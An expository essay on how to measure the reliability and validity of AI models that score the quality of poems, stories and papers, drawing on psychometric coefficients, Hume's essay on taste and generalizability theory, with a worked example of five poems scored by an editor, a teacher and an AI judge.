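# Measuring the reliability of AI judgments of taste and quality

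## What it means for a judgment of quality to be reliable or valid

An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or ranks works by their quality. People now use AI judges on poems, stories, essays and research papers. Anyone can check a model's answer to an arithmetic question against ground truth, an independent record of what is right, but no such record exists for the merit of a poem. Researchers therefore compare an AI judge's verdicts with a criterion, an outside verdict that takes the place of ground truth, such as expert ratings, reader votes or the standing of the journal that printed a paper. Or they test the judge without a criterion, by checking whether it gives the same verdict twice.

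Researchers in psychometrics, the theory of measurement in psychology and education, have studied scores of this kind for about a century, and they distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when it is repeated on something that has not changed. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of what people take it to measure.

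### Five poems and three judges

Suppose a small magazine receives five poems. An editor, a schoolteacher and an AI judge each score the poems from 1 to 10, then score them again a month later without seeing the earlier scores.

| Poem | Lines | Editor, 1st | Editor, 2nd | Teacher, 1st | Teacher, 2nd | AI judge, 1st | AI judge, 2nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
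| B | 24 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 18 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The AI judge could instead have made pairwise choices, picking the better poem in each of the ten possible pairs, or ranked all five poems at once. Its scores imply the ranking C, B, D, A, E, but a ranking contains less information than the scores do. In the first round, the teacher scored every poem two points lower than the editor did, yet their rankings are identical. Rankings and pairwise choices don't show severity, a judge's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others do. Severity matters to a magazine that prints every poem with a score of 6 or more, because it would print three poems based on the editor's first scores but only one based on the teacher's. Pairwise choices can also be inconsistent in a way that scores can't, since a judge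 may prefer A to B, B to C, and yet C to A.

Test-retest reliability is how consistently one judge marks the same work on different occasions. The AI judge does best on this measure because it repeated every mark, while the editor swapped the marks of A and B and the teacher swapped those of B and E. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different judges agree about the same works. The AI judge does badly on this measure because its favorite, poem C, came fourth out of five for both humans.

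Framing invariance means that a verdict stays the same when the only changes are to presentation that should not matter. Testing it takes a further experiment, such as printing poem E in another typeface or under a famous name and checking whether it still scores 4. Somebody has to decide beforehand which changes should not matter. The typeface probably should not, but moving the line breaks makes a different poem. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2026), Zhicheng Lin calls for much the same property under its older name, parallel-forms reliability, which requires a model to give equivalent results for prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. Lin cites work in which models' moral judgments swung when a label changed from "Case 1" to "(A)".

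None of this shows whether poem C deserves its 8. The AI judge ranked the poems exactly by number of lines, longest first, which is some reason to doubt the score. A judge that only counted lines would have perfect test-retest reliability, and its scores would not change with a new typeface either.

### Putting a number on agreement

The most familiar coefficient is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The correlation between the editor's and the teacher's marks in the first round is 1.00, although they never gave the same mark. A correlation doesn't depend on how severe a judge is or how widely the judge spreads the marks.

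Kappa applies to categories and corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance. If p<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which they agree and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected from how often each uses each category, then κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>). If we convert the first-round marks to "print" (6 or more) and "reject", the editor and the teacher agree on A, C and D, so p<sub>o</sub> is 0.6. The editor prints three in five and the teacher one in five, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Kappa is therefore 0.16 / 0.56, or about 0.29, even though the two judges' rankings match perfectly.

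Plain kappa ignores near misses, so a poem just under the bar and a hopeless one both count as rejections. It can also be low despite high agreement when one category dominates. If two editors each accept 5 poems in 100 and share 2 of those choices, they agree on 94 percent of the poems, but their kappa is only 0.37. *Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals* applies one correction for this problem and another for raters who use the categories at different rates. It uses a common scale on which a kappa of 0.5 is "moderate". *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, in which coders went through the same 30 videos twice, two weeks apart, uses a stricter scale on which 0.5 is "weak". Because the labels depend on the scale, the numbers are more informative than the adjectives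 in a paper's abstract.

Quadratically weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so 8 against 5 counts nine times as much as 8 against 7. The editor and the teacher differ by 2 on every poem, so their average squared gap is 4. If the editor's marks were paired with the teacher's at random, the expected average would be 8, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. Weighted kappa cannot distinguish differences in severity from differences in ranking, though here the shortfall from 1 is entirely due to severity. It also assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, which few people who mark poems would be sure of.

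The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the works. Each human judge's first-round marks have a variance of 2.5 across the poems, and the two judges' average marks, 6 and 4, have a variance of 2. There is no other variation, because the gap between the judges is the same for every poem. The absolute-agreement version of the ICC counts severity as error, so the poems account for 2.5 of the 4.5 units of variance and the ICC is 0.56. The consistency version leaves out severity, and the ICC is 1. The older, classical formula does not use information about which judge gave which mark, and yields 0.43.

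A spread like that can show whether judges differ systematically. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all three versions. If the values are nearly equal, there is no systematic difference between judges. If the consistency ICC is higher than the absolute-agreement ICC, there is a systematic difference, and the classical ICC is misleading. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on the right formula for test-retest studies, and noted that the US drug regulator asks for ICCs in its guidance without specifying how to compute them. A reader therefore can't interpret "ICC = 0.8" without knowing which formula was used. Every version also depends on which works are judged. Adding a dreadful limerick that every judge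 marks 1 raises the ICC, even though the judges are no more careful than before.

Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the family because it works with any number of judges and with missing data. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines it as α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement among marks for the same work and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if the same marks were assigned to works at random. For scores on an evenly spaced scale, disagreement is again the squared difference. Across all three judges in the first round, D<sub>o</sub> is 6.13 and D<sub>e</sub> is 6.19, so alpha is 0.01, about what one would expect from assigning the fifteen marks at random.

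Alpha treats the judges as interchangeable, and it is near zero here even though two of the three agreed entirely about the order. The user must also decide what kind of data the marks are, and the choice changes alpha. In Krippendorff's worked example, with four observers, twelve items and seven missing values, alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 if as ranks and 0.849 if as points on an even scale.

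| Coefficient | Editor and teacher, 1st round | Editor and AI judge, 1st round | AI judge, 1st and 2nd round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| Kappa (print or reject) | 0.29 | −0.67 | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.50 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | −0.30 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.56 | −0.41 | 1.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | −0.17 | 1.00 |

(A negative ICC cannot literally be a share of anything. It means that the judges differ more about each poem than the poems differ on average, and most analysts read it as zero.)

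A study's choice of coefficient depends mostly on the format of the verdicts. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, which compared Claude, Gemini and Llama with a consensus of medical experts in 2026, used an ICC for ratings on a scale and kappa for yes-or-no verdicts on faults. All the formulas in the table compare verdicts with other verdicts, not with the merit of the work being judged.

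### What a verdict on quality could be right about

The AI judge's 8 for poem C can be wrong only if the score is meant to measure or predict something. It could be a prediction that readers will enjoy the poem, or a claim about what qualified critics would agree on. A school or a competition might intend it to measure how well the poem meets a rubric, which is a list of features with marks attached to each. Or it could be a prediction of lasting reputation, that people will still read C when they have forgotten A. A poem that meets one of these standards may not meet the others.

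An old view holds that a work has no quality of its own for a judgment to measure. The philosopher David Hume set out a strong version of it in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) before answering it. On this view, only one of a thousand different opinions on a subject can be true, because an opinion refers to a matter of fact beyond itself. But "all sentiment is right" because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers can feel differently about one poem and all be right. "Beauty is no quality in things themselves", and disputing about it is as futile as disputing whether a food is really sweet or really bitter.

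Even on this view, an AI judge can try to predict whether the editor will delight in poem A. If that delight is a real event in the editor's mind, the prediction is either true or false. But the view leaves no grounds for telling the editor that the delight was an error.

Hume's reply begins with cases where nobody believes that all tastes are equal. Someone who ranked the verse of John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, level with Milton's would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as a mountain. This argument works only when one work is far better than the other, and Hume more or less concedes that the principle of equal tastes keeps its appeal when two works are close. That is a problem for anyone ranking submissions, since the hard decisions there are between a 6 and a 7. Hume also thought John Bunyan as far below the essayist Joseph Addison as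 Ogilby was below Milton, and few critics would now agree.

For harder cases, Hume looked to the judges. He held that a true judge of the arts has good sense, a delicate perception, practice in the art, wide comparison between works, and freedom from prejudice. Such people are rare, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He illustrated delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One finds it good apart from a hint of leather, the other good apart from a hint of iron. The others laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

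The key at the bottom of the barrel provides ground truth for the two men's judgments of the wine, and a poem has no equivalent. Hume wrote that their taste would have been just as delicate if nobody had emptied the barrel, but much harder to prove. In criticism, he thought general rules could serve the same purpose as the key. These rules are drawn from works that have pleased people in many countries and ages. One can show a bad critic a principle he already accepts in other examples, then show that it applies to the case at hand.

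Critics of Hume's essay have long complained that it is circular, because good works are those that true judges approve, and we recognize true judges by their approval of good works. Hume answered that whether a person has good sense, practice and no prejudice is a question of fact, open to dispute and evidence like any other. This seems right at least for practice and breadth of comparison, which we can establish about a critic without first deciding which poems are good. Delicacy is harder to establish this way, because the test for it relies on works that people already admire.

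Hume's essay also includes the other targets. His rules of art resemble a rubric, but they have no authority of their own because they only generalize about what has pleased. The Italian poet Ariosto broke many of them and still pleased readers, which Hume credited to the other beauties of his work. If readers enjoy the supposed faults themselves, then these are not faults and the rule is wrong. Hume's example of lasting reputation is Homer, who was admired in Athens and Rome and was still admired in the Paris and London of Hume's day. Hume thought authority or prejudice could make a bad poet popular for a while, but not permanently. *Hume's Sceptical Standard of Taste* (Jonathan Friday, 1998) finds hints in the text of four standards, namely rules, critics' decisions, an ideal spectator and the test of time, while Hume keeps suggesting that there is only one. The optimistic reading is that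 the standards coincide in the long run, but a magazine that must decide within days cannot rely on that.

Some of Hume's requirements for a critic bear directly on reliability coefficients. His demand for freedom from prejudice is close to framing invariance, since the critic should consider only the work and forget whether its author is a friend or an enemy. But he also wanted the critic of an old speech to adopt the point of view of the audience it was written for, so he did not regard all context as noise. He recommended reading an important work more than once, because a "flutter or hurry of thought" attends the first reading and because some ornate writing pleases at first but later loses its appeal. A judge who lowers a poem's mark on the second reading may therefore be judging it better, but the change will count as error in the test-retest coefficient.

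Hume also thought that judges can disagree without either being at fault. A reader's favorite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and people differ in whether they can forgive twenty absurdities for a single inspired stroke. He called such preferences innocent and thought that no standard could decide between them. Some of the disagreement between the editor and the AI judge might be of this kind.

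### Validity belongs to the interpretation of a score

Psychologists met a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which also lack a definitive fact to check judgments against. Before 1955, they usually validated a test by correlating it with a criterion. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) covers cases where no available criterion is adequate. In its example, a psychologist counts dots in a drawing test as a sign of "compulsive rigidity" and checks the count against psychiatrists' ratings. But a psychiatrist might have based a rating on seeing the patient straighten a desk blotter, which is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than the dots. If the counts and ratings correlate, the proper conclusion is that they have some factor in common, not that the ratings have validated the test.

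Likewise, high agreement between an AI judge and an editor would be evidence that their judgments depend on something in common, which could be the poems' merit or their use of rhyme. To find out which, Cronbach and Meehl recommended spelling out a network of expectations about the quality: what it should go with, what it should be independent of, and which changes should or should not move the score. Each expectation that holds up adds support for the claim that the score measures that quality. They also showed how to estimate roughly how much of the variation in a score is unrelated to the quality. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity test (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. The AI judge's marks correlate 0.96 with the number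 of lines, so if poetic quality is independent of length, about 92 percent of the variation in those marks has nothing to do with quality.

Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a test can become more trustworthy than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot to the touch. But observers agreed more about the mercury than about the feeling, melting points turned out to be regular, and eventually a theory of heat explained why. An AI judge might, in principle, surpass human critics in the same way. But thermometers came to be trusted over touch because their readings were regularly related to many other things and a theory explained those relations, and there is no comparable theory of literary merit. Until something of the kind exists, an AI judge's consistency is not a reason to consider it better than the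 critics it disagrees with. Cronbach and Meehl said explicitly that high stability can count for or against an interpretation, depending on the theory of the thing being measured.

Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick made this idea central in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), which treats validity as a property of the meaning of scores and not of the test. He used "score" broadly enough to cover ratings of the quality of artistic products. He named two threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when an assessment is too narrow and misses part of what it is supposed to capture, as a poetry rubric would if it covered only meter and spelling. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when an assessment is too broad and picks up something extraneous, such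 as a fixed preference for long poems. Messick described this contamination as reliable variance, so it recurs on every run.

He added that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but belongs in a test of wider mathematical competence. Similarly, length looks like a contaminant in a pile of five poems, but a judge of novels might reasonably give credit for sustaining a story over 400 pages.

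In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure for writing out the argument that leads from a performance to a conclusion or decision, and then testing its steps. More ambitious claims need more support. Brennan's *Commentary on "Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores"* (2013) lists the steps as scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. For the AI judge's 8, the steps would be roughly these. The 8 captures what was in the poem on this reading (scoring). Another run, or another similar judge, would also give about 8 (generalization). Poems that get an 8 here do well on the target outside the exercise, whether that is readers' enjoyment or something else (extrapolation). Printing C instead of A is therefore a good choice (decision). The evidence table in *Validation of educational assessments*,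 a primer on Kane's framework, lists inter-rater reliability under generalization. Extrapolation needs separate evidence, such as an authentic setting for the task.

Researchers disagree about whether the last step belongs under the word "validity". Gregory Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that support for what a score means and support for how people use it are incompatible concerns, and that combining them has held the field back. Shepard (2016) defends the consensus definition, which joins them, because people design and study tests for particular purposes. Cizek has a point about AI judges, since a score might predict editors' decisions well and still be a poor way to teach children to write. But Shepard's position guards against a common mistake, in which someone validates an AI judge for one purpose and a different institution adopts it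 for another. Under either definition, people who validate an AI judge have to state the purpose they are validating it for.

Each of the four targets requires its own evidence at the extrapolation step. If the 8 is a forecast of enjoyment, the evidence has to come from readers. A sample of the magazine's subscribers would read A and C without knowing the marks and report which they preferred. The editor's opinion carries no special weight in such a study, and a beginner's pleasure counts as much as a scholar's. The forecast has to specify which readers it covers, because subscribers to a poetry quarterly and fifteen-year-olds in a classroom may enjoy different things.

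Claiming that an AI judge agrees with qualified critics requires a panel of critics chosen for reasons other than their opinion of these poems. The critics also have to agree with each other. Otherwise there is no joint verdict for the AI judge to match, and a high correlation with one critic shows only that the AI judge resembles that person. The editor and the teacher do agree on the order of the poems. Two people and five poems are little evidence, but all of it counts against the AI judge.

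Conformity to a rubric comes closest to having a ground truth. If the rubric rewards regular meter, a reader can scan the lines and count how many are regular. A researcher can also spoil the meter of two lines in poem C and check that the mark for meter falls while the mark for imagery stays the same. But this kind of experiment can't establish that the rubric covers what makes a poem good. Hume made that point about Ariosto, whose poetry he thought pleased readers through other strengths despite breaking the rules.

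Nobody can wait two hundred years to check whether an AI judge correctly predicted a work's lasting reputation. Researchers can instead test whether the judge can distinguish old poems that lasted from old poems that were forgotten. But a language model's training data probably included a great deal of commentary on the poems that lasted, so a high score for a famous sonnet may reflect recognition rather than judgment. A fairer test would use works whose reputations formed after the model's training ended, but those reputations are too recent to show whether they will last.

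## What consistency can prove on its own

Evidence about readers, critics or lasting reputations has to come from outside the judge. Consistency is much easier to check, because anyone can run an AI judge twice on the same work. A judge that keeps changing its marks cannot agree closely with anything else, and some changes of verdict prove that it has made a mistake. But a judge that never changes its marks may still be a bad one, as splitting a score into parts shows.

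### The parts of a score

Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s to separate the sources of error in a score. For judges who mark works, it treats each mark as a sum:

mark = overall average + the work's own level + the judge's severity + the judge's particular response to that work + run-to-run noise

In the magazine example, the editor gave poem B a 7 and later an 8, while the AI judge gave poem C an 8 both times. The average of all thirty marks is 5.33. Two of the marks can be split into parts as follows.

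| Part | Editor's first mark for poem B | AI judge's first mark for poem C |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Work's own level | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge's severity (plus means lenient) | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| Judge's particular response | +0.50 | +2.00 |
| Run-to-run noise | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mark | 7 | 8 |

Poem C's score is average across the three judges. The AI judge gave it an 8, and its slight leniency toward every poem accounts for 0.67 points of the gap between that mark and the average. The other two points come from a response to poem C in particular that neither human shares. They don't look like noise, because the AI judge gave the same mark again.

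The work's "own level" is a true score, which is different from its merit. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that a true score is an average over replications of a measurement, and that the investigator chooses what counts as a replication. They reject the "platonic" reading, in which the true score is the thing the test aims to assess. If all three of the magazine's judges had scored the poems by counting lines, poem C would have had the highest level of the five, whatever its merit.

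Different kinds of repetition expose different parts of the sum.

| What the researcher repeats | What the differences reveal | What remains undetected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, same works, another run | Noise | Severity, particular responses, errors that all judges share |
| Several judges, same works, one run each | Severity, plus particular responses and noise mixed together | Errors that all judges share |
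| Several judges, same works, several runs each | Severity, particular responses and noise separately | Errors that all judges share |

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on designing tests for AI systems, uses three runs per judge because a single run can't separate particular responses from noise. It also points out that adding test questions doesn't offset a judge's liking for one system's answers, and that only adding judges helps. Similarly, if a magazine is choosing between two poets, reading fifty more poems by each won't cancel out a judge's fondness for one poet's style.

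The parts also determine how much averaging helps, because averaging shrinks only those that differ between the marks being averaged. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through an invented writing test in which differences between writers have a variance of 0.25. Writers' particular responses to the essay topic add 0.15, raters' particular responses to the writer add 0.04, and the remainder adds 0.12. The generalizability coefficient is the writers' share of this total, so one essay marked by one rater gives 0.25/0.56, or 0.45. Adding a second rater raises it to 0.52. Adding a second essay instead, marked by the original rater, raises it to 0.59, because the topic was a larger source of error than the rater.

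Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies the same method to AI judges. The data are simulated, so they don't describe any actual model, but Kishore knew exactly what went into them. Three models mark 120 short requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination. When one model repeats its marks under one wording, Krippendorff's alpha is typically 0.93. But the coefficient for a single mark is 0.74 if other models and wordings would have been equally acceptable. More than half of the extra error comes from how particular models respond to particular requests.

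Five runs of the same combination raise the coefficient only to 0.78, and by Kishore's formula more runs could never raise it above 0.80. One run each from three models gives 0.87. The proportions of variance can be quite different for real judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), run-to-run noise made up 44.7 percent of the variance in scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

The choice of works can also have a large effect on a reliability coefficient, as with the dreadful limerick. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers and so knew the correct verdicts. KR-20, which measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, although 4.72 percent of the judge's verdicts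 were wrong. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 for answers that differed only by chance to 0.68 for answers that differed widely.

Zhu therefore objects to a threshold in Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. They take a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Their coefficient is different, but it also falls when the works are alike. Zhu's objection seems right, since even an excellent judge's reliability would fall below 0.7 on a set of nearly identical poems.

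### An upper limit on agreement

Noise limits how closely two sets of marks can agree. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904. Suppose an AI judge's marks X are the sum of a stable part T and noise E, and a reviewer's marks Y are the sum of a stable part U and noise F. The reliability of X, written R<sub>X</sub>, is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part, var(T)/var(X). Likewise, the reliability of Y is R<sub>Y</sub> = var(U)/var(Y).

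If the noise is random, E and F have no relation to each other or to the stable parts. They widen the spread of the marks but add nothing to the covariance, so cov(X, Y) = cov(T, U). The correlation between the marks is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations:

r<sub>XY</sub> = cov(T, U) / (σ<sub>X</sub>σ<sub>Y</sub>)

Multiplying the top and bottom by σ<sub>T</sub>σ<sub>U</sub> and regrouping gives

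r<sub>XY</sub> = r<sub>TU</sub> × (σ<sub>T</sub>/σ<sub>X</sub>) × (σ<sub>U</sub>/σ<sub>Y</sub>) = r<sub>TU</sub> × √(R<sub>X</sub>R<sub>Y</sub>)

The correlation between the stable parts, r<sub>TU</sub>, cannot be more than 1, so the correlation between the marks cannot be more than the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Unreliability lowers the correlation between the marks, an effect psychometricians call attenuation.

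Suppose the AI judge has a reliability of 0.90 and a single human reviewer has a reliability of 0.34, which is about what researchers have found for journal peer review. The correlation between the judge's marks and the reviewer's can then be no higher than √(0.90 × 0.34), or about 0.55, even if the judge's stable marks perfectly match everything that reviewers have in common. Making the judge perfectly repeatable would raise this limit only to 0.58, because most of the noise is in the reviewer's marks.

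So a modest correlation with a human reviewer may not reflect badly on the judge. If a study finds a correlation of 0.45, dividing by 0.55 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.81 between the stable parts. But the accuracy of this correction depends on the reliabilities used. If the reviewer's reliability were 0.50, the estimate would drop to 0.67.

The 0.34 is a measure of agreement between different reviewers, so differences in individual taste count as noise. That is appropriate if the aim is to match reviewers in general. But a model trained on one person's past reviews might learn that person's tastes. Its marks would then no longer be independent of those tastes, and its correlation with that person could exceed 0.55. In a small sample, a correlation can also exceed the limit by chance.

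Averaging several reviewers raises the limit. The variance they share stays the same, while the variance of their noise is divided by the number of reviewers, k. If one reviewer has reliability R, the average of k has reliability

R<sub>k</sub> = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If three reviewers each have a reliability of 0.34, their average has a reliability of 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61. The AI judge's correlation with that average could then be as high as 0.74. Matching the judge's own reliability of 0.90 would take 18 such reviewers.

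The formula assumes that each added reviewer's noise is independent, but the noise in repeated runs of the same AI judge is only partly independent. From Kishore's simulated single mark of 0.74, the formula would predict 0.93 for the average of five runs. The actual figure is 0.78, because the model's particular response to each work is repeated in every run.

### The judge that counts words

A program that ranks stories by word count, longest first, would be perfectly consistent, but few people would accept it as a judge of fiction. It would rank the same stories the same way every time, regardless of the typeface or the author's name. Its preferences would also be transitive, which means that if it preferred story A to B and B to C, it would prefer A to C. A second copy of the program would produce the same rankings.

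The word counter has a reliability of 1, so the attenuation formula gives the highest possible limit on its correlation with a panel. Its actual correlation also depends on r<sub>TU</sub>, the relation between length and whatever the panel values, which could be strong, zero or negative. Repeating the count doesn't measure that relation, so high reliability allows high validity but doesn't make it more likely.

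More demanding tests would catch the word counter, because repeating a paragraph in a story raises the story's rank. But that result counts against the judge only because the tester already believes that repeating a paragraph doesn't improve a story, and that belief comes from knowledge of stories, not from a consistency test. A program that ranked stories alphabetically by their opening word would pass the same test, as long as the repeated paragraph wasn't placed at the start. A program that gave every story a 7 would pass every possible test of framing invariance.

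A real AI judge is unlikely to be this crude. A more realistic worry is that a judge tracks quality fairly well but also rewards length, so most of its marks look sensible. Kishore built such a preference into the simulated AI marks but not into the human ones. The average of twelve AI marks, one from each combination of model and wording, had a generalizability coefficient of 0.93. It also correlated 0.88 with the average of three human raters and met the usual benchmarks for automated scoring, but none of these results revealed the preference for length.

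Kishore compared the gap between AI and human marks with the length of each request. On a scale from 0 to 5, the AI marks rose 0.23 points more than the human marks for every extra 9.5 words. Finding this pattern required human marks and someone to suspect that length affected the AI marks.

### Averaging removes noise and leaves bias

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, illustrates the difference between bias and noise with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the rifle has a bent sight. A noisy team's shots scatter all around the bull's-eye. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye is invisible, an observer can still see how scattered the shots are but can't tell whether a tight cluster is in the right place.

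Researchers can measure noise without knowing the true value. Kahneman and colleagues give the example of film executives estimating the market for a movie. An observer could compare the estimates even if nobody made the film. In a commentary on Kahneman and colleagues' book, Jason Collins describes a simple measure. If one person recommends a price of $200 and another $400, they differ by $200 around an average of $300, so the noise is about 67 percent. Averaging this figure over all pairs of people gives a score for the organization. The same calculation would work for an AI judge's repeated marks for a poem.

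Suppose a poem deserves a 6 by an agreed standard, and an AI judge's marks for it average 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The expected squared error of one mark is the squared bias plus the variance, or 1 + 2.25 = 3.25. Averaging nine independent runs divides the variance by nine, which reduces the total to 1.25. Averaging a million runs brings it almost exactly to 1, because the average settles on 7, which is extremely repeatable but still a point too high.

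Averaging over different judges achieves more, since differences in their severity and in their responses to particular works partly cancel out. A preference that all the judges share does not cancel out, so it becomes part of what the analysis treats as the work's own level. Lee and Harris note that bias can reduce validity without affecting reliability. But if the amount of bias varies from work to work and the coefficient includes that variation, reliability rises. In Kishore's simulation, the variance credited to the requests themselves was 1.089 for the AI judges and 0.871 for the human raters, partly because the AI judges rewarded length. Kishore warns that real models may share blind spots because developers train them on overlapping data.

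*Signal failure*, a review of *Noise* in the magazine Prospect, questions whether noise is error when there is no true value to miss. This objection has some force when different people disagree about a poem. Hume's young admirer of Ovid and older admirer of Tacitus differ, and on his account neither is mistaken. The objection has less force when one AI judge, under the same instructions, gives the same poem a 5 on one run and an 8 on another. If a magazine relied on these scores, the poet's chance of publication would depend on which run it happened to use. That would be a defect in the procedure even if the poem had no true score.

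### When raising reliability lowers validity

Making a measure more reliable can make it less valid. The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the "attenuation paradox" in 1954. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, traces the discovery to Harold Gulliksen in 1945 and describes an analysis by Ledyard Tucker from the following year. Tucker considered a test whose questions are all equally hard. If each question became perfectly reliable, anyone who passed one would pass them all, and the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. The results would be perfectly consistent, but they couldn't distinguish a good student from an excellent one. A ten-point poetry rubric would have the same problem if every poem earned either all ten points or none.

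The paradox can also arise when a measure becomes narrower. Suppose that an editor's overall impression of a poem has a reliability of 0.60 and that its stable part correlates 0.90 with quality as the magazine defines it. By the attenuation formula, the impression correlates 0.90 × √0.60, or about 0.70, with quality. A rubric that covers only meter and spelling might have a reliability of 0.95 but a stable part that correlates only 0.50 with quality. The rubric's correlation with quality is then about 0.49, although its reliability would allow a correlation of up to 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the impression.

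Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, found a similar trade-off in real data. They took ten questions from a depression questionnaire that 242 patients had answered and chose five of them in two ways. One set maximized Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability that is high when answers to different questions correlate strongly. The other maximized the correlation with a clinical diagnosis.

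| Questions | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen for alpha | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Five chosen for prediction | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Full questionnaire of twenty | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The two short sets had only one question in common. Smits and colleagues selected and tested the questions on the same patients, so the 0.40 for the prediction set may be somewhat too high. But the reason for the difference applies beyond this study. Questions that correlate strongly with each other tend to predict the same part of the diagnosis, so a more varied set covers more of it. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* that selecting questions for what they have in common narrows what a test measures.

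Noise still places an upper limit on agreement, but that limit depends on the true reliability. Smits and colleagues explain that alpha usually underestimates reliability, and does so badly when the questions are varied, so the true reliability of the prediction set may be well above 0.63. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a comment on a checklist for analyzing questionnaires, strongly disputes the checklist's claim that a tool cannot be valid unless researchers have shown it to be reliable. The comment is right that a low alpha doesn't rule out validity, though a score that was pure noise could not be valid for anything.

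How often the paradox matters in practice is less certain. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, Lord (1954) replied to Loevinger that the usual correlation coefficient was unsuitable. He still found the paradox with a suitable coefficient, but over a smaller range, and he thought people greatly exaggerated its extent in actual achievement and aptitude tests.

Kane's version of the paradox, derived from the effects of standardization, may be the most relevant to AI judges. Fixing the conditions of a measurement removes the variation between conditions, but it also builds the peculiarities of the chosen condition into every score. If an AI judge's marks vary, a user can make them more repeatable by using only one model and one wording and lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. But as Kishore notes, a low temperature doesn't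 reduce the differences between models or wordings. The user no longer sees those differences, and the marks now depend entirely on one model's response to one wording.

### What a change of verdict proves

Inconsistency supports a firmer conclusion than consistency does. Suppose an AI judge prefers story A to story B, then prefers B when it reads them in the opposite order. If reading order has no bearing on which story is better, at least one verdict is wrong (both are, if the stories are equally good). We can conclude this without knowing which story is better, but the reversal doesn't show which verdict to discard. Similarly, if a judge applies one standard throughout and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one of the three verdicts is wrong.

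The argument holds only if the change is irrelevant, which depends on what the verdict is about. Adding a famous author's name to a poem should not affect a verdict on its craft. But readers may enjoy a poem more when they believe a great poet wrote it, so an AI judge that predicts enjoyment could give a higher mark when the name appears and be right both times. If the judge gives marks instead of making choices, it also matters how exact the marks are meant to be, since a 6 and a 7 don't conflict if each means "about 6 or 7".

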